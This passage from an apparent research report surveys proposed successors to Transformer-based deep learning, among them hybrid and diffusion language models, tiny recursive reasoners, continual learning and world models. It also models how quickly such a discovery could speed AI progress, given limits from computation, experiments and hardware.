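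Lahoti and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, the best version of Mamba-3 averaged 57.6 per cent on a set of language tests and a Transformer averaged 55.4. Enlarging the Transformer from 880 million parameters to 1.5 billion, which takes about 1.7 times the computation, raised its average by 2.6 points. At that rate, a Transformer would need about 1.6 times the training computation to match Mamba-3 on these tests, but only about 1.2 times to match it at predicting text. The layers in this version of Mamba-3 can take twice as long to train as the simpler Mamba-3 layers, so there may be no saving in training. Mamba-3's perplexity was about 2.5 per cent lower than the Transformer's at every size tested, from 180 million parameters up, so its advantage shows no sign of growing quickly with scale.

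The saving in running time is much larger for long inputs. When the models read 16,384 tokens and then generated text, the simpler Mamba-3 finished about 7 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size, even though the Transformer read the input faster. With 512 tokens, the two took about the same time.

A fixed-size memory also has to discard information. On a test of extracting facts from web pages, the simpler Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and the Transformer 48.9. A network with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5. Lahoti and colleagues predict that layers with fixed-size memory will mainly be used in mixtures like this one. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the runs used roughly 10^21 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the largest runs of 2025.

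### Hybrids in released models

Large companies already build models that mix linear layers with attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter Nvidia model that combines Mamba and attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams arrived at this ratio independently, and that a one-to-one ratio wastes memory while a seven-to-one ratio hurts recall.

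*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers help build the query and the attention layers then do the lookup. A query such as "where is the key now?" depends on the gist of the text so far, which a compressed memory can hold, but the answer may depend on one exact word.

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot reported the first hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons, on short texts as well as long ones. Its linear layers refine Gated DeltaNet by letting different parts of the table fade at different speeds. A summary of the paper gives a 75 per cent smaller KV cache and 6 times faster generation with a million tokens of context. The cache is smaller because only a quarter of the layers need one that grows.

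*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba, directly compares three models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and all trained on the same 480 billion tokens. The hybrid averaged 53.8 per cent over nine tests, compared with 49.9 for the full-attention model and 51.2 for a hybrid whose less compute-intensive layers attended only to the nearest 128 tokens. This is decent evidence that hybrids don't reduce quality. But each design was trained at only one size, with about 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the result can't be used to estimate how much training computation hybrids save.

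The same report gives a much larger efficiency gain for the finished model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which roughly matches its predecessor on 14 tests with about a ninth of the training computation. The reduction comes from activating a third as many parameters and training on a third as many tokens. Because the researchers also changed the optimiser, the connections between layers and other parts, the result doesn't show how much the hybrid layers contributed. A 9-fold gain is about a year of progress at Epoch AI's best guess for the recent rate. The predecessor had come out earlier the same year, so even with all the changes combined, the model was only modestly ahead of the trend.

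Hybrids have also reached the largest open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on the company's linear attention. hfviewer (2026), a site that catalogues models, reports Moonshot's claim that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, its predecessor from a year earlier. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, a 2.5-fold gain takes a little under 11 months, so K3's progress is no faster than the old trend. This gain, too, comes from several changes together. Moonshot hasn't shown how a full-attention model of the same size would have performed, and an outsider could hardly afford to check.

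### Language models that generate by diffusion

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. They can't easily go back and revise a word, and longer answers take proportionally longer. Diffusion language models instead fill in many tokens at once.

In the most common kind of diffusion language model, the developer hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and trains the network to predict them from the context on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts every blank, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats until no blanks remain. If each pass keeps four tokens, a 32-token passage takes 8 passes instead of the 32 needed to generate one token at a time. Most large versions work on blocks of 4 to 32 tokens and generate the blocks from left to right.

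*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive ones among open models of comparable accuracy, and up to 10 times as fast among commercial systems. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists a 5-fold speed-up for Google's Gemini Diffusion. These figures all come from the models' developers.

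A 2025 study found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training computation as an autoregressive one to predict text equally well. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, also from 2025, attributes part of the gap to the difficulty of the task, since a diffusion model has to learn to fill in text in any order, not only left to right.

Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to see how much of the gap remained with current methods. They first measured a 17.8-fold gap, roughly confirming the older measurement, and then made three changes.

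| Step | Training computation relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Original kind of diffusion model, older scoring method | 17.8 |
| Same models, scored in the order they actually write | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, with separate parts for finished and blank text | 7.8 |
| Same design, blocks of 8 | 4.6 |
| Same design, blocks of 4 | 3.0 |

The smallest blocks need the least compute to train but allow the least parallel writing. At the rate of algorithmic progress Ho and colleagues measured, a 7.8-fold compute disadvantage puts diffusion about two years behind.

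These comparisons are at 10^20 FLOP, with models of up to 2.1 billion parameters, and larger runs might narrow the gap. Extending the fitted curves by six orders of magnitude, to 10^26 FLOP, would shrink the original design's 12.8-fold disadvantage to about 5-fold, but the 7.8-fold disadvantage only to about 7-fold. Diffusion would still be behind. One of the study's senior authors, Volodymyr Kuleshov, also helped develop block diffusion, so outside confirmation of the lower figures would be useful.

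Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a developer uses the model. If training takes 7.8 times as much chip time and running takes 2.5 times less, the developer saves chip time overall only when running the autoregressive version would have taken more than about 11 times the chip time of training it. Very popular models might pass that threshold, and so might an AI researcher that a company runs in millions of copies.

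Developers can also avoid some training by starting from an existing model. *dQwen3.5* (2026) builds diffusion models on Qwen3.5's hybrid network. It makes the attention layers bidirectional and keeps the Gated DeltaNet layers running left to right.

### Small recursive reasoners

Two tiny networks drew attention in 2025 because they seemed to reason well with few parameters and little training data. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) from the Singapore company Sapient, has 27 million parameters. Its developers trained it on only about 1,000 tasks and reported a score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older ARC Prize benchmark in which the solver works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

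HRM works in bursts, during which a fast module updates its internal state several times for each update of a slow module. Its developers compare the slow module to a planner and the fast module to a worker handling the details. At the end of a burst, the network produces a draft answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it feeds the draft state back in and refines it. Finally, it solves rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the puzzle and takes a majority vote.

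ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* is an unusually good independent test of HRM. The model scored 32 per cent on hidden tasks, which ARC Prize called impressive for its size, but only 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then examined the system's components.

- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size cost only about 5 points, without any tuning of the Transformer.
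- Going from no refinement to one round added 13 points, and eight loops doubled the score of one.
- Refinement mattered mostly during training. A model trained with it did over 15 points better even when it answered in a single pass.
- Training only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the other 560 tasks, still gave 31 per cent.

HRM also answers each puzzle without being given its examples. Its input is the new grid and an identification number, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose number it hasn't trained on. ARC Prize concludes that training stores a small program for each puzzle in the weights, which is far from a general ability to reason.

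*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps the repeated refinement that worked in HRM but replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters. The network updates a scratchpad several times from the question and the current answer, then updates the answer from the scratchpad, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, more than most language models of the time, with under 0.01 per cent of their parameters. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition reached 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

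*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), an outside analysis, found limits similar to HRM's. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added about 11 points to the score, replacing a puzzle's identification number with a blank reduced accuracy to zero, and the model reached most of its accuracy after the first round of refinement. These models are good evidence that refinement helps a small network learn a narrow set of puzzles. Nobody has shown that they could learn language or research skills with similarly little computation, as a successor to deep learning would need to do.

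### Why the gains end up inside existing systems

However it works internally, a layer takes in a list of numbers for each token and puts out another, so engineers can replace three layers in four and keep the chips, the training data and most of the software. They have good reason to keep some attention layers, which recall exact words better, even though layers with a fixed-size memory take less compute. Replacing layers can also make training harder. *What Broke & Why* traces a training crash to the special software that the linear replacement layers need.

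Attention, the old component, is also still improving. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* records that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, kept all 69 of K3's linear layers and changed the other 24 to sparse attention, in which a small indexer selects the relevant earlier text. Alibaba made a similar change and measured its sparse version at 7.6 times the speed of full attention for reading a million tokens and 4.9 times for writing. These tests cover only the attention operation, so the whole model speeds up by less.

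Savings at run time still matter for a takeoff, because Forethought's S includes anything that lets the same chips run more AI researchers. A 6-fold increase in generation speed would be about 2.6 doublings of S, or eight months of progress at the pace before full automation. But the 6-fold speedup applies only to work with very long contexts.

Gradual absorption of new methods into the Transformer makes a jump less likely, but it doesn't rule out a change of paradigm. In Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, recurrent layers have already replaced about three quarters of the attention layers. If developers later replaced the rest, most of the change would already have happened, over several model generations and with progress roughly on trend. A discontinuity would require a method that can't be combined with attention in this way, or one whose advantage appears only when developers adopt it in full.

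| Challenger | What changes | Claimed gain | Scale tested | Who checked it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | Fixed-size memory replaces attention | 2.2 points over a Transformer; about 7 times faster on long generation | 1.5 billion parameters | Its developers, Lahoti and colleagues | Research model; earlier Mamba layers are in released hybrids |
| Linear-attention hybrids | About three quarters of attention layers replaced | 75% smaller KV cache; 6 times faster generation at a million tokens | Quality compared at 25 billion parameters; released at 2.8 trillion | Developers only, though several companies chose similar designs | In large released models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia |
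| Diffusion language models | Many tokens written at once | 2.5 to 10 times faster generation, for 3 to 13 times the training computation | Training cost compared up to 2.1 billion parameters | Two studies agree on the original gap; Wang and colleagues found the smaller ones | Open and commercial models available |
| HRM | Two small modules and a refinement loop | 41% on ARC-AGI-1 | 27 million parameters | ARC Prize: 32% on hidden tasks, mostly from refinement and training on the puzzles | Research model |
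| TRM | One tiny network and a refinement loop | 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 | 7 million parameters | *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*: depends on puzzle numbers and voting | Research model |

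## Candidate replacements for the way models learn

Most networks that compete with the Transformer still learn mainly from human-written text, and their weights stop changing before release. Some researchers think this way of learning is the real limit on AI, and investors have given a few of them large sums to develop a replacement.

### Learning after release

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. The model can use information in the text it is reading, but loses it when the text is gone.

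Continuing to train a model can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the weights that older skills depended on. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of simple image-sorting tasks. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. They largely fixed this by continually resetting a few of the least-used units to random values.

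Behrouz and colleagues at Google point out that a Transformer has memories at two extremes. What attention stores changes with every token, while the weights never change after training. Their network, Hope, adds memories in between. It replaces part of each layer with a chain of small networks, and each one updates its own weights after a set number of tokens, using the sum of the updates computed from those tokens. The networks that update more often adapt and forget quickly, and the slower ones preserve what the faster ones overwrite. Another part of Hope calculates its own learning rates from the text. Backpropagation still sets the starting weights, so Hope is a deep network that keeps learning after training.

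Hope's most relevant result comes from a test in which models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. After an ordinary model studied one language and then the other, its translations were almost as poor as before it had studied either. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory also studied them one after the other, and it did nearly as well as the ordinary model did when it studied each language separately.

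Hope also did better than a Transformer as a plain language model. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, Hope averaged 58.0 per cent on eight language tests and the Transformer 53.4. With 760 million parameters and 30 billion tokens, Hope averaged 52.3 and the Transformer 50.1. The larger Transformer used about 5.7 times as much computation as the smaller one and scored 3.3 points higher. At that rate, a Transformer would need about 3 times the computation to match Hope at the smaller size and about 12 times at the larger. Leaving out one test on which the larger Transformer did worse than the smaller one lowers these figures to about 2.5 and 8.

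A scale-dependent improvement would produce a saving that grows this fast. However, extending the trend to 10^26 FLOP implies a saving of more than 10,000-fold, and two small runs by one team are far too little evidence for that. The calculation also assumes that Hope needs no more computation per token than a Transformer, although it does extra work to update itself. Even a real 12-fold saving would equal only one to two and a half years of progress at the rates that Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues estimated. Most of Hope's lead also doesn't come from its memories that update at different speeds, because removing them worsened its result by only 0.8 points.

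The Transformer was still better at recalling exact details. It scored 67.3 on extracting facts from US drug regulator documents, while Hope scored 41.9. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited size has to forget something to make room. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt Titans, the earlier Google design that Hope extends, because Google had not released the code. The rebuilt version did not always beat established methods, though its memory component consistently helped.

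Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, take a simpler approach. Their model is a Transformer that can attend only to the most recent 8,000 or so tokens, but it keeps training on the text it reads:

new weights = old weights − η · (gradient of the error in predicting the latest tokens)

where η is the step size. In ordinary training, developers look for weights that predict well as they are. Tandon and colleagues look for weights that predict well after these updates, so the model learns how to learn from a text. They update only part of the last quarter of the network and keep a fixed component alongside it to protect older knowledge. With 3 billion parameters, the model made as good use of longer texts as full attention did and ran 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens. That speed-up is worth about four months of progress in Forethought's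 S, and only for long inputs.

Better prediction doesn't show that a model has learned something it can use later. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 made-up facts and updated a small set of added weights once. The correct answers became more probable, but the models never produced them when asked. This shows that the usual measurements can improve without any useful memory, though not that the approach fails, since one update is a weak attempt at teaching. Song and colleagues also reviewed 24 papers on such methods, most of which had not tested whether a model could use a fact after the original text was gone.

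Forgetting may also be less of a problem than the case for new methods assumes. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that after six existing models were trained further on text from after their cut-off dates, five of them also got better at questions about earlier events. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards storing new knowledge outside the network, in notes and libraries of reusable skills. If periodic retraining and good notes are enough, continual learning will be another gradual improvement. If they aren't, a method that lets an AI researcher learn from months of its own work would be a new ability, and effective compute would be a poor measure of its value.

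### Predicting abstract representations of the world

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world and that predicting raw video is a poor way to learn about it. Predicting every pixel requires predicting how each leaf on a tree will move, which is nearly impossible and almost never matters.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It hides part of a video and trains one network, the encoder, to turn the visible part into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, then estimates the list that an encoder would produce for the hidden part:

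error = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder′(hidden part) |

The encoders can leave out unpredictable details. They could also reduce the error to zero by producing the same list for everything, which would be useless. To discourage this, encoder′ is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder, and training doesn't adjust it directly.

The best-known result is Meta's V-JEPA 2. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it trained on more than a million hours of internet video and identified 77.3 per cent of actions correctly on a standard test of motion understanding. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan movements for real robot arms on tasks it had not been trained on. Meta reported that the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65 to 80 per cent of the time.

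The model needed only 62 hours of robot video, but it had first trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. It also scored well below people on the tests of physical common sense that Meta released with it, on which people scored 85 to 95 per cent. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) acknowledges that the robot's abilities depend on what information the learned representation contains. JEPA also relies entirely on deep learning, since its encoder is a large Transformer trained by backpropagation. It may be a much better way of learning from video, but nobody has shown that it produces skill at language or research with less computation.

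### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they think progress from human data alone is slowing. They propose agents that act over long periods and learn from rewards based on real results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate rather than from a person's opinion of its advice.

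DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although some problems took it up to three days.

AlphaProof shows that a model can learn from experience when human examples run out, but the method uses a lot of it. If each of its 100 million attempts had required a day-long laboratory experiment, 10,000 laboratories working at once would have needed about 27 years. Song and colleagues point out a further difficulty for deployed assistants, which get sparse, informal feedback instead of checkable rewards.

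AI research falls between proofs and laboratory experiments in how quickly results can be checked, because small tests are quick but the training runs that matter can take months. AlphaProof's agent is a large neural network that began as a language model, and developers already train reasoning models by trial and error, so this approach also extends deep learning more than it replaces it.

### Searching for programs

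François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, thinks deep learning generalises poorly to problems unlike its training data. He proposes program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it has seen and then runs that program on new cases. Two or three examples can be enough, because a wrong program will usually fail on at least one of them.

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 50 operations available at each step, there are about 10^17 programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations per step, about 10 million would remain, which a computer can check quickly. For programs of twenty steps, the guided search would still have to check about 10^14. Longer programs need a better guide or a library of larger building blocks, and nobody has shown that either approach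 scales to programs as complex as a capable AI system.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write around 8,000 short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 task and kept those that fitted the examples. This scored about 43 per cent on hidden tasks, far more than GPT-4o did by answering directly. *ReaComp* (Naik, 2026) turns a language model's reasoning into reusable programs that solve many later tasks without the model. Both methods can greatly reduce the data or computation needed for problems with a short, exact rule. But both depend on a large language model to suggest the programs, and no short rule is known for recognising a face or judging whether a research idea is promising. Results on the ARC benchmarks also support Chollet's side less clearly than they did, since GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people.

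### Learning rules inspired by the brain

To adjust a weight, backpropagation uses the exact strength of every connection between it and the network's output. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this literally. Local rules change a connection using only signals available at that connection. The simplest are

Hebbian rule: change in weight = η · x · y

delta rule: change in weight = η · (t − y) · x

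where x is the activity coming in, y the activity going out and t the desired output. The Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when both ends are active, and the delta rule corrects an error.

It is hard to train many layers without backpropagation, because a connection deep inside the network has no obvious target. Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) gives each layer its own goal: respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. It did about as well as backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits but somewhat worse on small photographs. Hinton thought it unlikely to replace backpropagation where power consumption doesn't matter. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several earlier brain-inspired methods on ImageNet and found them far worse than backpropagation.

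Local rules have had more success as a form of memory. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use a version of the delta rule to update a memory table at each token, while backpropagation trains everything else. In Behrouz and colleagues' tests, networks using only a Hebbian rule for this memory averaged 52.6 per cent and those using only a delta rule averaged 51.4, slightly below the Transformer's 53.4.

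None of these results cuts the data or computation needed for learning by orders of magnitude. The brain may use local rules only because of a physical restriction that chips don't share, so Byrnes's forecast depends on the brain's learning algorithm being better in some other way.

### The companies

The following figures for three new companies come from Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) and the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026).

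| Company | Main bet | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the new money |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion including the new money |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from much less data | $180 million | $1.5 billion |

These sums show what investors believe could happen. The best public evidence for the first two bets comes from work the founders did at their previous employers, such as V-JEPA 2 at Meta and AlphaProof at DeepMind. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) mentions no research result from Ineffable in September. The company's new head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, led the work on DiscoRL, so it may also use automated search to find its learning rules. Ineffable has arranged to use Nvidia's newest chips through Google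 Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), which suggests it expects to need a lot of computation, unlike the system that Byrnes describes.

The start-up Flapping Airplanes comes closest to promising a jump. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, and that the company might replace gradient descent entirely. The estimate describes how much room for improvement exists, and the company was still at the research stage. The second start-up, Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is also looking for architectures that need far less data.

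Chollet and Mike Knoop launched Ndea in 2025 to pursue program synthesis. Turing Post presents the company as a continuation of ideas Chollet set out in 2019, so the case for it still rests mainly on his argument and other people's experiments.

Funding for alternatives could make a surprise less likely. If AMI Labs, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes spend $2.3 billion on them, these approaches are no longer neglected, and by Christiano's rule a better method should appear in a weaker form first. But the rule works only if others can see the weaker form, and a start-up that plans to build superintelligence has good reasons to keep an early success secret.

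## How quickly a discovery could raise capabilities

A better learning algorithm has no effect outside the laboratory until someone has tested it, trained a large system with it and put that system to work. If a company can do this in a week, capabilities could jump. If it needs a year, ordinary progress in the meantime reduces the new system's advantage over existing ones, and rivals may hear of the idea.

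### From idea to working system

A change to how a network learns usually goes through four steps.

1. Researchers train small networks for minutes or hours and compare the new method with a well-tuned version of the old one. Random variation and badly chosen settings can hide a good idea or flatter a poor one.
2. They repeat the comparison at larger sizes, often going up tenfold each time. Each size may need new settings, and some methods that work in small networks break down in larger ones.
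3. They train the full system, which can take three months or more at the frontier. If the run fails late, they lose most of that time.
4. They train the system further to follow instructions, test its safety and write software that runs it efficiently on their chips.

When a new method is scaled up, the larger training runs take most of the time. Suppose a developer's chips can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The same chips would need nine days for 10^25 FLOP, 22 hours for 10^24 and 13 minutes for 10^22. A researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast as a person can design these runs sooner, but the chips take just as long to complete them.

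A discovery may also improve only part of the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that stall because the total computation is the sum of what two necessary steps require. If a company uses half its training computation on predicting text and half on trial and error, a method that cuts the first half 100-fold reduces the total by slightly less than half. The company gets the rest of the gain only if it also cuts the second half.

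### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Even with millions of automated researchers, a company still needs chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that automated research alone would drive an explosion, partly because they think AI progress needs experiments and data as well as thinking.

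Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research effort is

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here K is computation for experiments, L is cognitive labour and γ is the weight of computation. If σ is 1 or more, enough cognitive labour can make up for any shortage of computation. Forethought's equations assume that σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computation puts a ceiling on research effort. With equal weights, unlimited cognitive labour would multiply research effort by 2 if σ is 0.5, by 5 if it is 0.7 and by about 500 if it is 0.9. The size of the bottleneck is therefore very sensitive to σ, which nobody knows well.

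Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computation per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. On this basis Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion without more chips.

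Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x · (research computation / training computation)

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. It would be 1,000 if tests at a thousandth of the full size were as informative as full-size ones. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing. The two estimates of σ differ so much because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages even as the price of computation fell.

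The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computation was always a third of training computation. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. The first estimate is also uncertain, because a different way of calculating the price of computation lowered it to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

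The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works in large systems. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, since researchers have fitted useful scaling laws to small runs, but extrapolation may become harder to improve as the frontier moves further from those runs. They add that more efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for the frontier run, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. AI systems that extrapolated better than human researchers would help, because they would raise x.

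Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current strength of the feedback loop without choosing a value for σ. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. With their values for the first and third, this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect of each point is increasing.

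Some models do not address this question. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* studies when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and explicitly excludes shortages of computation for training and experiments.

A bottleneck makes a discovery less likely, because researchers can test fewer candidates. It also slows ordinary progress, so a discovery of a given size puts its owner more months ahead. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little computation, such as making a finished model run faster, and to help less with architectures. They also mention that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might find a very sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning after release, which could turn narrow progress into broad progress.

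### Gains that small tests miss

An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives an extreme example of algorithms that pay off only in large training runs:

capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, because the smaller of A and T is still 10. The better algorithm pays off only once T grows as well. Developers have increased training computation by four to five times a year, so they would need about a year and a half to make T ten times larger. A software explosion with a fixed stock of chips would have to find that computation elsewhere, for example by taking chips from experiments.

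Researchers can look for a new method's rising advantage over deep learning by testing both at several sizes and estimating where their performance curves will cross. This works if performance changes smoothly with size, but fails if an ability appears only above some size, as in-context learning does in networks trained on enough text.

### The time each round takes

Ord treats AI improvement as a series of rounds, with each system helping to build a better one. Models that use smooth equations can reach infinite capability at a finite date, because better AI contributes to the next improvement immediately. If each round takes a fixed time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can then grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite by any date.

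An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes three months and each later one half as long as the one before, the total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

and infinitely many rounds fit into half a year. If the nth round takes 3/n months instead, the rounds still get shorter and shorter, but their total length grows without limit. Oddly, the gain from each round hardly matters for this result. Adding the same small amount every time is enough if the rounds shrink fast enough, whereas no increase in the gains is enough if they don't.

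Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains will soon run out if the model stays the same. Better initial training takes months to produce gains, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He expects progress to accelerate as AI replaces slow human steps, then settle into fast exponential growth once generation times stop shrinking, and finally level off.

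With Forethought's median inputs, training would become roughly 20 times as efficient in the first three months after full automation if every gain immediately helped the next round of research. If the AI researchers had to wait three months for a new training run before they improved, the same equations give a gain of only about 6 times. The true number is probably in between, because developers can keep improving a trained model and can immediately use better software for running it.

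A discovery might shorten the rounds. A method that needed a hundredth of the computation could match the results of a 90-day training run in about 22 hours, so developers could complete many more rounds a year. But companies have so far mostly used better algorithms to train more capable systems, and have kept their runs long. During an explosion, they would have to choose between a large gain every three months and a smaller one every few days.

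### Limits to parallel research

More researchers may not speed up the slow steps. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by running the same process twice, but a second research team that does the same work as the first adds almost nothing of value, because an idea has to be discovered only once.

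Forethought's λ allows for some duplicated work, but at the median of 0.6, doubling research input makes progress about 50 per cent faster, whether a company has a thousand researchers or a billion. If there is a limit on parallel work, further doublings would eventually stop helping. Chan and colleagues add that such equations may not hold for an AI workforce that grows a hundredfold in months, because the historical data behind them come from periods when research grew by a few per cent a year.

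Researchers testing a new learning algorithm can try a thousand candidates at once at the smallest size, but they can't choose settings for the largest test until they have seen the results of the middle ones. Five stages of at least two days each therefore take at least ten days, however many researchers there are. They could guess the settings and run all the stages at once, but wrong guesses would waste a lot of computation. This limit would remain even if Liang's claim that insight must happen one step at a time proved wrong, because it comes from the experiments.

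### Fit with existing chips

A method can fail because it doesn't suit the chips of its time. Sara Hooker, in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), argues that research ideas often win because they match the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than their rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the important ideas by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at doing many multiplications in parallel. Graphics chips, which engineers later developed for video games, were good at it.

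A discovery could greatly reduce the hardware needed to train a network of a given size. In 2012, a Google team used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a network with about a billion connections. A year later, another group trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

Today's AI chips are specialised for multiplying large tables of numbers, so a successor that also relies on this operation would have an advantage. An algorithm that constantly looks up scattered items in memory, or makes different decisions for each connection, might need far fewer operations than deep learning and still run more slowly. Its owner would have to wait years for a suitable chip, or adapt the algorithm and lose some of its advantage. New low-level software would take less time than a new chip, especially with AI programmers.

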